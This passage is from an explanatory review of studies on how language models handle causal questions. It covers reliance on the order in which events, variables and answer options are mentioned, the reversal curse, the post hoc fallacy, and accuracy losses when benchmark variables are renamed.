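In a smaller run with 4,500 training scenarios, the gap between scores with and without matching order was widest for the pairs that came up most often. With this little training, the results also depended on the wording. The model trained on "Y followed X" still scored 94.44% with matching order and 3.70% without, while the one trained on "X preceded Y" scored only 52.77% and 35.18%.

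### Cause and effect in ordinary text

Ordinary text also varies in whether it mentions the cause or the effect first. Joshi and colleagues searched the Pile, a large public collection of training text, because Llama 2's training data was not available. They listed 40 familiar causal pairs, such as smoking and lung cancer or poverty and homelessness, and looked for places where both terms appear within 50 characters of each other. Among pairs with at least 100 such places, the cause came first 60.77% of the time.

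A model that always guessed "cause first" for these pairs would therefore be right about three times in five. This only weakly supports the claim that the heuristic helps models on ordinary text. The ratio is almost the same as in the most mixed fine-tuning set, where 60% of the statements named X first, and the heuristic had already weakened with much less mixing. Some pairs may have a far more lopsided order than the average, and the heuristic would help a model most on those pairs. The count also does not cover pairs that are not causal, so it cannot show whether order helps a model tell causes from things that are merely associated. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) also appeals to common patterns in training text to explain why some models did worse when a passage named the effect first.

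Better evidence that ordinary training produces position heuristics comes from a task that doesn't involve causes. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as which of two countries is larger. They tested models at many points during training, with each pair in both orders, and checked whether a name's frequency in the training text, its position in the question, or the correct answer best predicted the models' answers.

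Small models with 163 million parameters went through up to three phases during training. At first they chose the more common name. Then they consistently preferred either the first or the last name in the question. Finally, if the training text contained enough examples of the task, they learned to answer correctly. When such examples made up 0.01% of the text or less, the models kept choosing by position. At 0.1% they eventually stopped doing so, and at 1% they skipped that phase.

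Chan and colleagues found the same sequence in OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on natural text. The versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never moved beyond choosing by position. The 13-billion version began to answer correctly after training on about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion version after about 400 billion tokens. The researchers suggest that the models learn whatever is easiest in each phase: choosing by frequency requires only counting, choosing by position requires some knowledge of sentence patterns, and answering correctly requires facts about both countries.

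Model size helped here but made no difference in Joshi and colleagues' test. The two results are compatible because natural text contains information that helps models learn to answer correctly, and the larger OLMo-2 models were able to use it. The fixed-order fine-tuning text contained nothing that would help models learn to use the verb. Nobody has tracked answers to causal questions through training in this way, so it is unknown whether models go through a similar phase of relying on position when answering them.

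### Mistaking earlier for cause

Removing the position heuristic exposed another error. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements about time in which either event could be mentioned first, and wrote the test options in both orders, so the models had to use the meaning of the sentences.

Some of Llama 2 7B's inferences were correct. If X happened before Y, then Y cannot have caused X, and the model drew this conclusion for 76.85% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing between the two options. After training on statements about place, it chose "no causal relation" for 84.5% of unrelated pairs, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

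But the model also tended to conclude that X caused Y because X happened first, which is the post hoc fallacy that people commit too. With three options, Llama 2 models of all three sizes made this inference more often than the 33.3% expected from guessing, and larger models made it more often than smaller ones. When the only options were "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", the 7B model chose "X causes Y" for 71.29% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

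These answers count as errors only because the text did not justify them, since the researchers measured the fallacy on pairs in which X does cause Y in the hidden graph. Events from the same causal chain probably appeared together more often than unrelated events, and a model could reasonably have treated that as a sign of a causal link. Testing pairs that are ordered in time but causally unrelated would have been more informative, but the paper reports no such result for models trained on time alone.

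Explicit causal statements in the training text reduced the fallacy. For some pairs, the researchers added sentences such as "event10 can cause event12", and for unrelated pairs they added denials such as "event6 does not cause event8". On pairs without any such statement, the model then chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y", even though X did cause Y in those pairs too.

The models learned little from counterfactual statements, which should be the most useful. These stated, for example, whether Y would still have happened without X, given no other cause of Y. After training on them, Llama 2 7B identified 28.70% of the true causal links, slightly below chance, and correctly ruled out a link for 53.5% of unrelated pairs, slightly above chance. Larger models were better at ruling out links but not at finding them. A model trained on all three kinds of statement found 63.88%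 of the true links, but its training text included the statements about time, so the post hoc fallacy could account for many of them.

### The reversal curse

The position heuristic resembles a failure with facts about people that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the training text gave the name first, the largest model supplied the description from the name for 50.0% of test prompts. It never supplied the name from the description, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. When the training text gave the description first, the model supplied the name 96.7% of the time and the description 0.1% of the time.

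Berglund and colleagues tried several remedies without success. They used models of different sizes, gave 30 paraphrases of each fact, and included other facts in both orders so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. The failure of the last remedy makes it more likely that the mixed training text in Joshi and colleagues' experiment helped because the tested pairs themselves appeared in both orders.

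Real facts showed a similar gap. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33%. The researchers treat this result as tentative because they did not know what GPT-4's training data contained. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) provides further evidence by estimating how much a given training text affects a model's output. In a 52-billion-parameter model, swapping the English and Mandarin halves of translation examples reduced their influence at least tenfold.

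The passive version of Joshi and colleagues' test is also a reversal task. After reading "event10 preceded event12", a model can correctly complete "event12 is caused by event" only by going from 12 back to 10. In the celebrity test, the model's answers were no better than random because it had no learned link from description to name, whereas in the causal test it made the same mistake almost every time because the competing sentence, "event10 is caused by event12", followed the order it had learned.

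Despite the reversal curse, models could infer "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same celebrity data. The model reversed almost none of the facts correctly after fine-tuning on the data, but almost all of them when the whole dataset was in the prompt. They also found some success after fine-tuning when a fact belonged to a larger body of connected facts. For example, if a model has read that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact may help it answer that eagles are birds.

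### Why learning runs in one direction

Berglund and colleagues' brief explanation is that training a model on "A is B" makes B more probable after A. Storing information about A where the model represents B might also have been useful, but that training step doesn't reward it.

According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), Zhu and colleagues later proved that training a simplified one-layer model on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B but not the weight from B to A. The probability of the forward answer approaches one, while that of the reverse answer never rises above random guessing.

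Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reached a similar result for a slightly different one-layer model. Its weights form a table that gives each possible answer a score for each name in the question. Suppose that the model learns the husbands of Alice and other women. Training raises the score of "Bob" when the question is about Alice's husband. When the question is about Bob's wife, all the women get the same score:

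score(Alice) − score(any other woman) = 0

Surprisingly, the researchers could change this by adding sentences that contain no new information and only map each name to itself, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". They proved that in their small model, these sentences make the difference above positive, so the model picks Alice. Training favours the simplest table that fits the data, and when the table has to link each name to itself, the simplest one also links Bob back to Alice.

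The method worked only partly in a real model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. It required a roundabout wording for the women's names ("The wife of Alice's husband is Alice"), and it raised accuracy on reversed questions from almost zero to about 50%. Accuracy was nearly 100% for single-token names but only about 10% for three-token names.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the difficulty to how a model represents names. They suggest that the representation a model forms when it reads "Alice" differs from the one it uses to predict "Alice", so the model doesn't connect what it learns using one with what it learns using the other. To test this, they gave each person or thing a single fixed symbol instead of a name made of tokens, and trained standard models on many facts in both directions. The models could then reverse facts they had seen in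 only one direction. Their average score was between 0.81 and 0.98, on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first.

Another approach is to change what the model has to predict. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. They argue that more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and may never appear in the other order.

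*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined a method that trains models to fill in words hidden from a sentence. On the celebrity facts, two versions of this method scored 86.4% and 45.0% on reversed questions. Both fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the name that came first. The models therefore learned to answer reversed questions only if training sometimes made them predict the first name.

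Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that even the successful models probably store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, because the models' internal states for the two were far apart. If causal knowledge works the same way, a model that has learned what smoking causes could still fail to answer what causes lung cancer.

### From completing sentences to answering questions

More recent models still do worse on reversed questions, but mainly when they have to produce the answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they asked for the item that the article mentions second and, in a reversed question, for the one it mentions first. The models did worse on the reversed questions, but this disadvantage disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice.

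Letting a model reason before it answers also helps. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not state directly, with some of the largest gains on reversed questions. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason about facts it had learned. On pure reversals, the trained model did much better than chance by proposing answers and checking each one in the direction it had learned. It still did much worse than when the facts were in the prompt, because its checks were unreliable.

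Joshi and colleagues' completion test measures recall, because its score depends on how easily a model produces one event number after another. The question "Is lung cancer caused by smoking?" already includes both events, so the model only has to judge the relation between them. That is closer to multiple choice, where the newer models had no trouble with reversed facts. The near-total reliance on order in the completion test may therefore overstate how much order affects answers to yes/no questions.

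The experiment used labels such as "event12" that carry no meaning, so the models could not use what they already knew about storms or diseases to judge which cause was plausible. The result was strongest when the training text never varied the order, whereas ordinary text names the effect before the cause about two times in five. Llama 2 is also several generations old. The experiment shows that next-word training can teach a model the order in which text mentions two events instead of the causal relation between them. It does not show how often this happens with real causes in current models. Finding out would require knowing in what order their training text mentions each cause and effect.

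## The order of events, variables and answer options in the prompt

A prompt also puts things in order, and "position" can mean three different kinds of order:

- **Event order** is the order in which a text tells events. "The road flooded because it had rained" mentions the flood first, although the rain came first.
- **Variable order** is the order in which a question or data table names variables without saying how they are related. A table might have a column for rainfall followed by one for flooding.
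- **Option order** is the order of the possible answers in a multiple-choice question.

A model may be sensitive to one of these and not to another. The experiments mostly used models from 2024 or earlier.

### Stories told backwards

Yamin and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) generated about 2,500 short stories to test the effect of event order. They had a language model invent events, such as rain or plants growing, and linked a random selection of them into a causal chain. The model then wrote one sentence for each link, making clear that the effect would not have happened without the cause. In forward stories, each sentence named the cause before the effect, and the sentences followed the chain from start to end. Backward stories reversed both orders.

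The story about the art exhibition that led to a wine tasting and then a charity fundraiser is told backward, starting with the fundraiser, which "was made possible because of" the tasting. The models read such stories and answered yes/no questions about random pairs of events. Under the prompt's instructions, indirect causes counted, so the correct answer to whether the exhibition caused the fundraiser is "yes". A model that assumes the event mentioned first is the cause would answer "no", because the story mentions the fundraiser before the exhibition.

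GPT-4o did very well on the forward stories. Its accuracy was lower on the backward ones, and it fell further as the chains grew from four events to eight, twelve and more. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor giving worked examples helped significantly. One of the three examples was a backward story about rain, plants and oxygen, but the correct answer in all three was "yes", so none of them showed the model how to reject a false cause.

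The backward stories test whether GPT-4o followed the plot. Its high scores on the forward stories don't show this, since a model that relied only on event order would also get those questions right.

The effect of length is harder to interpret. In a four-event chain, 3 of the 6 pairs of events are neighbours, but in a twelve-event chain only 11 of the 66 are. Most questions about a long story therefore concern indirect causes, and answering them requires combining several sentences. GPT-4o may have relied more on event order in long stories because it failed to track the chain.

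The backward stories differ from the forward ones in more than event order. A sentence that names the effect first often needs the passive voice, as the fundraiser sentence does, so part of the drop could come from the passive. In a second experiment, Yamin and colleagues took chains from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims extracted from Wikipedia and other web pages. They reversed the order of the links but did not require each sentence to name the effect first. A backward story about bankruptcy, for instance, includes the active clause "Her bad credit had led to the rejection". GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, still did worse on the backward stories, which suggests that the order of the sentences matters too.

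GPT-4o wrote these stories one link at a time, and some of them also repeat earlier clauses. In the bankruptcy story, the "sting of rejection" ignites the same fire in three successive sentences. A forward version needs less repetition, so the backward stories may also be longer and clumsier.

People can follow the backward plots. Some of the researchers, who had not seen the original chains, worked from 100 randomly chosen stories and reconstructed the chains correctly in 98% of cases. But reconstructing a chain is a different task from answering yes/no questions about pairs, and GPT-4o was also good at reconstruction.

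### Reading the answer from a graph

Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to write out the whole causal chain of a story, for example "art exhibition → wine tasting → charity fundraiser". They took the answers from this chain instead of asking the models yes/no questions. The exhibition counted as a cause of the fundraiser if it appeared anywhere to the left of the fundraiser in the chain.

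With this method, GPT-4o did as well on backward stories as on forward ones. It could therefore extract the right causal order from a backward story, even though its yes/no answers about the same story often contradicted that order. So the model probably did not simply misunderstand the sentences.

When the researchers gave GPT-4o the story along with the chain it had extracted and asked the yes/no questions again, the improvement on backward stories disappeared. They suggest that extracting a chain forces the model to work through the whole story, and that it goes back to the shortcut when the prompt includes the story again. Putting a correct analysis into the prompt therefore does not guarantee that a model will use it.

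The chain method has some built-in advantages over separate yes/no questions. In the CauseNet experiment, the prompt listed all the events in random order and told the model to arrange them in a single chain, so the model couldn't treat any two events as unrelated. A chain also can't make the exhibition a cause of the fundraiser and the fundraiser a cause of the exhibition, as separate yes/no answers can. Telling a model to build a single chain from the events in an ordinary news report would be harmful, because it would invent causes for events that merely appear in the same article.

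Yamin and colleagues also tested more complicated structures. In one story, heavy rain causes both a power outage and flooded streets, which together cause a traffic jam. GPT-4o did somewhat worse on such stories than on simple chains, but the difference was much smaller than that between forward and backward stories. In the CauseNet experiment, extracting a graph did not significantly improve its answers about these structures.

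### When the story contradicts what the model knows

A model's parametric knowledge, which it learned in training, can also lead it to misread a story. Yamin and colleagues wrote stories that conflict with this knowledge, such as one in which a stressful job leads to lack of sleep and then to happiness. They told all of these stories with causes before effects, so a model that relied on event order would have answered correctly. But GPT-4o generally found the right relation only when that relation agreed with its parametric knowledge.

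To find such conflicts in CauseNet, the researchers first asked each model, without giving it a story, whether one event typically affects the other and whether such an effect would be atypical. A "no" followed by a "yes" counted as a conflict. About 5% of the relations conflicted with the model's knowledge. One example is a chain that leads from streambank erosion to higher prices. The researchers collected 100 texts with conflicts and 100 without, each describing three to nine events. A model wrote some, and the others were made up of real sentences from the web. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

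| Text | Conflict with knowledge? | GPT-4o, direct answer | GPT-4o, step by step | GPT-4o, from its graph | Llama 3.1 8B, direct answer | Llama 3.1 8B, from its graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | No | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| Written by a model | Yes | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 | 61.4 | 98.2 |
| Real sentences | No | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 | 81.6 | 95.1 |
| Real sentences | Yes | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 | 48.8 | 93.2 |

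The text considerably influenced GPT-4o's answers about the conflicting pairs. The texts link these pairs, so the correct answer is "yes", and a model that used only its knowledge would have answered "no" every time. GPT-4o answered "yes" about half the time with the real sentences and two-thirds of the time with the model-written ones. Yamin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relies heavily on its knowledge and is unable to grasp the specific causal chains in the text, but the second claim is too strong.

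Some of the "no" answers may even be reasonable. One of the real-sentence texts states that higher prices generally reduce demand, and then that reduced demand and more competition for soybeans and corn caused lower prices. Together these form a chain from higher prices through reduced demand to lower prices. But the two sentences come from different sources, and a careful reader might not conclude that the higher prices in one caused the lower prices in the other. The graph method avoids this problem because it treats every event in the chain as a cause of all the later ones, which matches the answer key.

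This could explain part of the gap between 52.1% and 93.2%. It is less convincing for the model-written texts, where the gap is still 31.5 percentage points even though each sentence had to follow logically from the one before.

### Cause-first and effect-first sentences

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* tested event order in shorter texts. It collected causal statements from Wikipedia, news, and medical and scientific writing, and rewrote each one both with the cause first and with the effect first. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Falcon-40B. Some models did significantly worse when the effect came first, especially when the text used expressions such as "contribute to" or "stem from" instead of "because" or "due to".

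The rewritten texts also contained irrelevant details and intermediate events, which can themselves cause errors. In a related test, adding irrelevant material between the cause and the effect caused more errors than adding it before or after them. As the distance grew, up to 150 words or ten extra entities, the models missed more true causal links and accepted more false ones. Distance may contribute to the errors in Yamin and colleagues' long stories, where the two events in a question can be many sentences apart.

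These are modest findings, and the paper uses them to support a much stronger position: language models should have no say in whether a causal link exists or which way it runs. Part of its argument is theoretical. Next-word prediction gives the probability of a whole text as a product:

P(text) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

A structural causal model instead computes each variable's probability from its direct causes alone. The paper concludes that language models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes.

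The formula for text holds for any sequence of words, including a perfectly accurate explanation of what causes what, so it does not rule out any ability. It also describes words, whereas the other formula describes variables. The case against using the models has to rest on experiments. Experiments on event order found a problem in some models with some kinds of text.

*ExpliCa* (Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a data set that varies both the order of events and the meaning of the connecting word. English sentences can state a cause before its effect, as in "It rained, so the match ended", or after it, as in "The match ended because it rained". "Then" and "after" can likewise present events that merely follow each other in either order. Including both kinds of relation lets researchers test whether a model treats "after" as if it meant "because".

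The seven models tested often confused the order of events in time with cause and effect, and the order of the events strongly influenced their performance. Even the best models struggled to reach an accuracy of 0.80. This confusion resembles the post hoc fallacy that Joshi and colleagues found in Llama 2 after fine-tuning. Here, however, the connecting word is in the prompt, so the models did not have to remember anything about the events.

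Miliani and colleagues also measured perplexity, which expresses how predictable a model finds a text:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Perplexity can be computed without a question or answer options. Model size affected perplexity scores and answers to prompts differently, which suggests that the two do not measure quite the same ability.

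A model can misjudge a story told backward in two ways. It may place the first-mentioned event first in time, or it may order the events correctly and still name the first-mentioned one as the cause. Yamin and colleagues' yes/no questions don't distinguish these two errors, because the causes in their chains also happen before their effects.

*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two invented festivals happened first. "Daxday happened once Wugfest took place" and "Once Wugfest took place, Daxday happened" describe the same timeline in opposite orders of mention. Because the festivals don't exist, a model has to rely on the connecting word. The 17 open models tested generally did better than chance on such questions, and models trained to reason did best, so these models could often work out a timeline from a single sentence. Stories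 told backward require the same skill across many sentences. Nobody asked GPT-4o which event happened first in the stories it got wrong, though doing so would help explain those errors.

### The order in which a prompt lists variables

A model may infer a causal order from the order in which a prompt lists variables, even if the list gives no information about how they are related. Cai, Liu and Song (2024), in *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models tables of real measurements and asked them to suggest which variables cause which. In some prompts, they replaced the column names with invented words such as "bryoto", "nienet", "feouni" and "alphan", so that the models could not use prior knowledge of the variables.

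When asked to reason step by step about these tables, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 mostly followed the order of the columns. A typical answer was that bryoto causes nienet, nienet causes feouni, and feouni causes alphan. In one case feouni actually caused nienet, but GPT-4 gave the opposite answer, which Cai and colleagues attribute to nienet being listed first. The models usually began by describing how the columns were correlated. A correlation doesn't show which variable is the cause, so the models may have used the column order to choose.

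This shows guessing from order more clearly than a backward story does, because the model has no sentence to misread. The guessing also seems to depend on the model lacking other information. On a table of family members' heights with the real names, GPT-4 got a perfect score in all 15 random column orders tested. With invented names, its average score fell to 0.29 out of 1.

A rough calculation shows how much of that low score column order could explain. The score, called F1, rewards finding true links and penalizes false ones:

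F1 = 2 × correct links / (proposed links + true links)

The family table has four variables and three true links. A model that makes each column a cause of the next proposes three links. In a random column order, a given cause stands immediately before its effect a quarter of the time, so 0.75 of the three links are correct on average. The expected score is 2 × 0.75 / (3 + 3), or 0.25. A model that makes every column a cause of all the later ones proposes six links and gets half of the true ones on average, for a score of 2 × 1.5 / (6 + 3), or 0.33.

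Either habit might produce GPT-4's score of 0.29 on the family table. On two other tables of the same size, with invented names, it scored 0.43 and 0.44, which is better than either habit would produce. These scores don't contradict what Cai and colleagues saw in the step-by-step answers, because the prompts asked only for the links, not for reasoning. But they suggest that GPT-4 got some information from the measurements, not only from the column order.

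Cai and colleagues recommend shuffling the columns for every run and averaging the results. This stops a lucky column order from inflating a model's score. But if someone asks a model about a table only once, the answer may still depend on the column order.

### The order of the answer options

In *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024) changed only the order of the answer options. Their questions came from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of drugs for men who had survived a heart attack. In the placebo group, death rates differed by 13.1 percentage points between men who took their pills as instructed and men who did not. Since the pills contained no drug, much of the difference probably came from confounders, variables that influence both whether a patient takes the pills and whether he dies. Researchers later reduced the difference to 2.5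 points by adjusting for a better choice of confounders.

The models had to classify 172 variables, such as smoking, age and blood type. One version of the question offered these options:

- A. Not a confounding variable
- B. A confounding variable
- C. Not sure

The other version moved "Not sure" to the top, which made "A confounding variable" option C. Huntington-Klein and Murray asked the model each version ten times and recorded whether it called the variable a confounder always, sometimes or never.

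| Model | Variables that changed category | Variables that switched between "always" and "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o | 65.7% | 16.3% |

The larger percentages overstate the effect of option order, because the models sampled their answers at random. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of calling a variable a confounder, whatever the order of the options. It will do so in all ten runs about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and otherwise the variable will usually count as "sometimes". Two batches of ten runs would then put the variable in different categories about 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though order has no effect.

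GPT-4o switched completely on 28 of the 172 variables and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 8, giving the same answer ten times with the options in one order and the opposite answer ten times with them in the other. Moving the options must have changed those answers, because the chance of a complete switch from random sampling is only about two in a million, even for a variable on which the model is evenly split.

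This is a serious weakness in a tool for choosing confounders, but it is not evidence of a position heuristic about causes. The wording of the question and the variable it concerns are the same in both versions, and so is the event that comes first. A model might be biased toward a certain letter or the last option, and it could show the same bias in a geography quiz. To connect the result with causal reasoning, researchers would have to show that option order matters more for causal questions than for others.

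The two effects are easy to confuse when the options are causal directions. Suppose a question asks how storms and power cuts are related, and the options are "Storms cause power cuts" and "Power cuts cause storms". Each option names its cause first, so a position heuristic can only depend on the order of the variables in the question. The table compares the choices of a model that takes the first variable in the question as the cause with those of a model that always chooses option A.

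| Named first in the question | Option A | Correct answer | First variable is the cause | Always option A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storms | Storms cause power cuts | A | A | A |
| Storms | Power cuts cause storms | B | B | A |
| Power cuts | Storms cause power cuts | A | B | A |
| Power cuts | Power cuts cause storms | B | A | A |

All three models give the same answer in the first layout, so a test that used only this layout would not reveal either habit. A test that used all four layouts would distinguish the models.

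A preference for certain options can't by itself explain the drop on Yamin and colleagues' backward stories, because forward and backward stories used the same answer format. It also can't explain why GPT-4 followed the columns in Cai and colleagues' tables, because those prompts offered no options.

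## Replacing variable names while keeping the causal structure

GPT-4 did worse on Cai and colleagues' tables when the columns had invented names, but in that task it had to find the causal links in raw measurements. Renaming is a cleaner test when the prompt states the correlations or probabilities in words, because a careful reasoner then doesn't need meaningful names.

### Reversing the alphabet

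Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, introduced Corr2Cause, a set of about 208,000 problems whose variables are named only with letters. Each problem lists which variables correlate and which are independent, followed by a causal claim. Suppose A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. If there are no other variables, A and B must both cause C, so the claim "A directly causes C" is valid. If the problem includes only the fact that A correlates with B, the claim "A directly causes B" is invalid, because B could cause A instead.

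None of the 17 existing models that Jin and colleagues tested did well. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29 out of 100, while random guessing scored 20. Fine-tuning on the problems raised many models' scores above 90. To find out whether these models had learned a general skill, the researchers reworded the test problems without retraining the models. They paraphrased the causal claim in one version and renamed the variables in the other by reversing the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. The table gives F1 scores for four of the fine-tuned models.

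| Fine-tuned model | Original wording | Paraphrased claim | Reversed alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.74 | 55.45 | 67.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 94.29 | 55.95 | 31.99 |
| LLaMA 7B | 91.98 | 56.41 | 53.92 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.52 | 65.01 | 46.96 |

All 17 fine-tuned models scored lower after either change. They may have learned to use alphabetical order as one clue. Jin and colleagues generated causal graphs in which arrows run only from earlier variables to later ones. If the letters follow the same order, a model can reject "B directly causes A" without considering the correlations, and reversing the alphabet makes this clue misleading.

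The errors of RoBERTa-Large MNLI, the best model, partly fit this explanation. It recognized at least 94% of the valid claims about indirect causes before the renaming, but afterwards only 30% in one phrasing and 18% in another. It still recognized about 70% of the valid claims about direct causes after the renaming, so it must have used other clues too.

Models can do better by working through the problem in steps. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) split each Corr2Cause problem into a fixed series of smaller questions that follow a standard procedure for inferring a causal graph from correlations. This improved five models' results, and the improvement persisted when the researchers renamed the variables or paraphrased the problems.

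### How Caliper renames a question

Corr2Cause uses abstract letters from the start, whereas Yu and Zhou began with familiar names. Their procedure, Caliper, turns the names in a CLadder question into placeholders in five steps:

1. Take the variable names from the list that CLadder stores with each question.
2. Number them in the order in which they first appear: X1, X2 and so on.
3. Give plurals and other forms the same placeholder, so that "wife" and "wives" match.
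4. Replace longer names first, so that "tar deposit" becomes one placeholder.
5. Leave the numbers, causal verbs and probability terms as they are.

Yu and Zhou assume that renaming a question's variables preserves its causal graph, probabilities and query, and therefore its correct answer. One of their published examples shows how the renaming works and where it can fail.

| | Original | Renamed |
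|---|---|---|
| People who do not drink coffee | 42% chance of "ringing alarm" | 42% chance of "ringing X1" |
| People who drink coffee | 66% chance of "ringing alarm" | 66% chance of "ringing X1" |
| Question | Will drinking coffee increase the chance of ringing alarm? | Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1? |

The correct answer is "yes", because 66% is more than 42%. Qwen2.5-14B answered "yes" to the original and "no" to the renamed version. But Caliper replaced "drinking" in the question and left "drink" in the evidence, so the renamed version doesn't include the fact that "X2 coffee" means drinking coffee. A reader can guess this, but the two versions no longer contain the same information.

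Another published example has a worse fault. "Freckles" becomes X3 in the evidence, but the renamed question, as printed, is about X2, the placeholder for "treatment". Such faults may be rarer in the whole set, because Yu and Zhou picked the three examples where the model's confidence fell most. They acknowledge that the procedure sometimes produces ungrammatical phrases, but not that it can produce a question that doesn't match its evidence.

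Many questions have the same answer after the variables are renamed. *Vernier* (Yu, 2026), a follow-up to Caliper, includes a question about husbands setting an alarm. They set it 77% of the time, and it rings 76% of the time when they do and 26% when they don't. The question is whether the alarm is less likely to ring than to stay silent. The overall chance of ringing is 0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26, or about 0.65, so the answer is "no" whether the text says "alarm" or X3.

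### What renaming cost on CLadder

Yu and Zhou tested five smaller models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, and nine larger ones, with 70 billion or more. The larger group included Llama 4, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives average accuracy in percent and losses in percentage points, calculated from the unrounded accuracies.

| CLadder questions | Models | Familiar names | Placeholders | Loss |
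|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 5 smaller | 50.8 | 51.2 | −0.4 |
| Interventional | 5 smaller | 61.8 | 54.2 | 7.6 |
| Interventional | 9 larger | 64.2 | 57.5 | 6.7 |
| Counterfactual | 5 smaller | 56.0 | 53.4 | 2.7 |

On the interventional questions, 13 of the 14 models did worse with placeholders. The exception, Hermes-3-405B, did 0.8 points better. Among the smaller models, the loss was largest (10.7 points) on questions about whether one variable raises or lowers the chance of another. These questions are closest to statements a model could have memorized, such as "smoking causes cancer". The loss also varied by topic, with 21.3 points for stories about vaccines and 12.1 for stories about smoking. In stories about water, the models did better with placeholders.

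Familiar names therefore seem to account for much of what these models got right. Guessing would score about 50%. The smaller models scored 11.8 points above that on the original interventional questions, and renaming removed about two-thirds of this advantage. It removed about half of the larger models' advantage. The names may have helped for the wrong reason. For example, when asked whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered "no" but switched to "yes" after the renaming. Yu and Zhou suggest that its original answer relied on how implausible the link sounds.

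They also use two comparisons to rule out the possibility that placeholders make any question harder. The first uses observational questions, where renaming did not lower accuracy. But even with familiar names, the models scored about 50% on these questions, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen.

The other comparison uses CLadder questions whose variables already had invented names. Replacing one meaningless name with another did not lower the smaller models' accuracy on average. This is what Yu and Zhou's explanation predicts, but again their accuracy could not have fallen much. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to every interventional question of this kind, Mistral-7B answered "yes" to 92% of them, and the other three models scored near chance. Invented words probably also have fewer related forms, like "drinking" for "drink", that Caliper could fail to replace. The comparison therefore doesn't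 separate the effect of losing familiar names from the effect of damaged sentences.

The effect also looks smaller in a larger sample. Yu ran four models on 1,000 CLadder questions and found losses of 1.0 to 2.2 points, none clearly different from zero. Including questions that were not interventional dilutes the effect in this sample. Averaging Caliper's three levels equally gives losses of 3.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 4.5 for Qwen2.5-14B and 3.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. The same models lost 1.9, 1.5 and 2.2 points in Yu's larger sample. The two Qwen models lost 2.4 and 2.8 points in another of Yu's evaluations with 1,000 questions.

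### Answering without written reasoning

Low accuracy on CLadder is less surprising because the models had no chance to write out a calculation. Yu and Zhou scored the answers by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the reply. The question about the husbands requires two multiplications and an addition, and many interventional questions require a similar weighted average. A model that can describe the right method could still fail to carry it out in one step.

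Prompts that asked for written steps gave inconclusive results. One produced no usable answer almost half the time, perhaps because Yu and Zhou limited replies to 256 tokens. A more structured prompt cut the average loss from 7.0 to 3.8 points, but three of the five models did worse on the original questions with it than without it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost only 3.2 points on the interventional questions, although about a fifth of its replies contained no usable answer.

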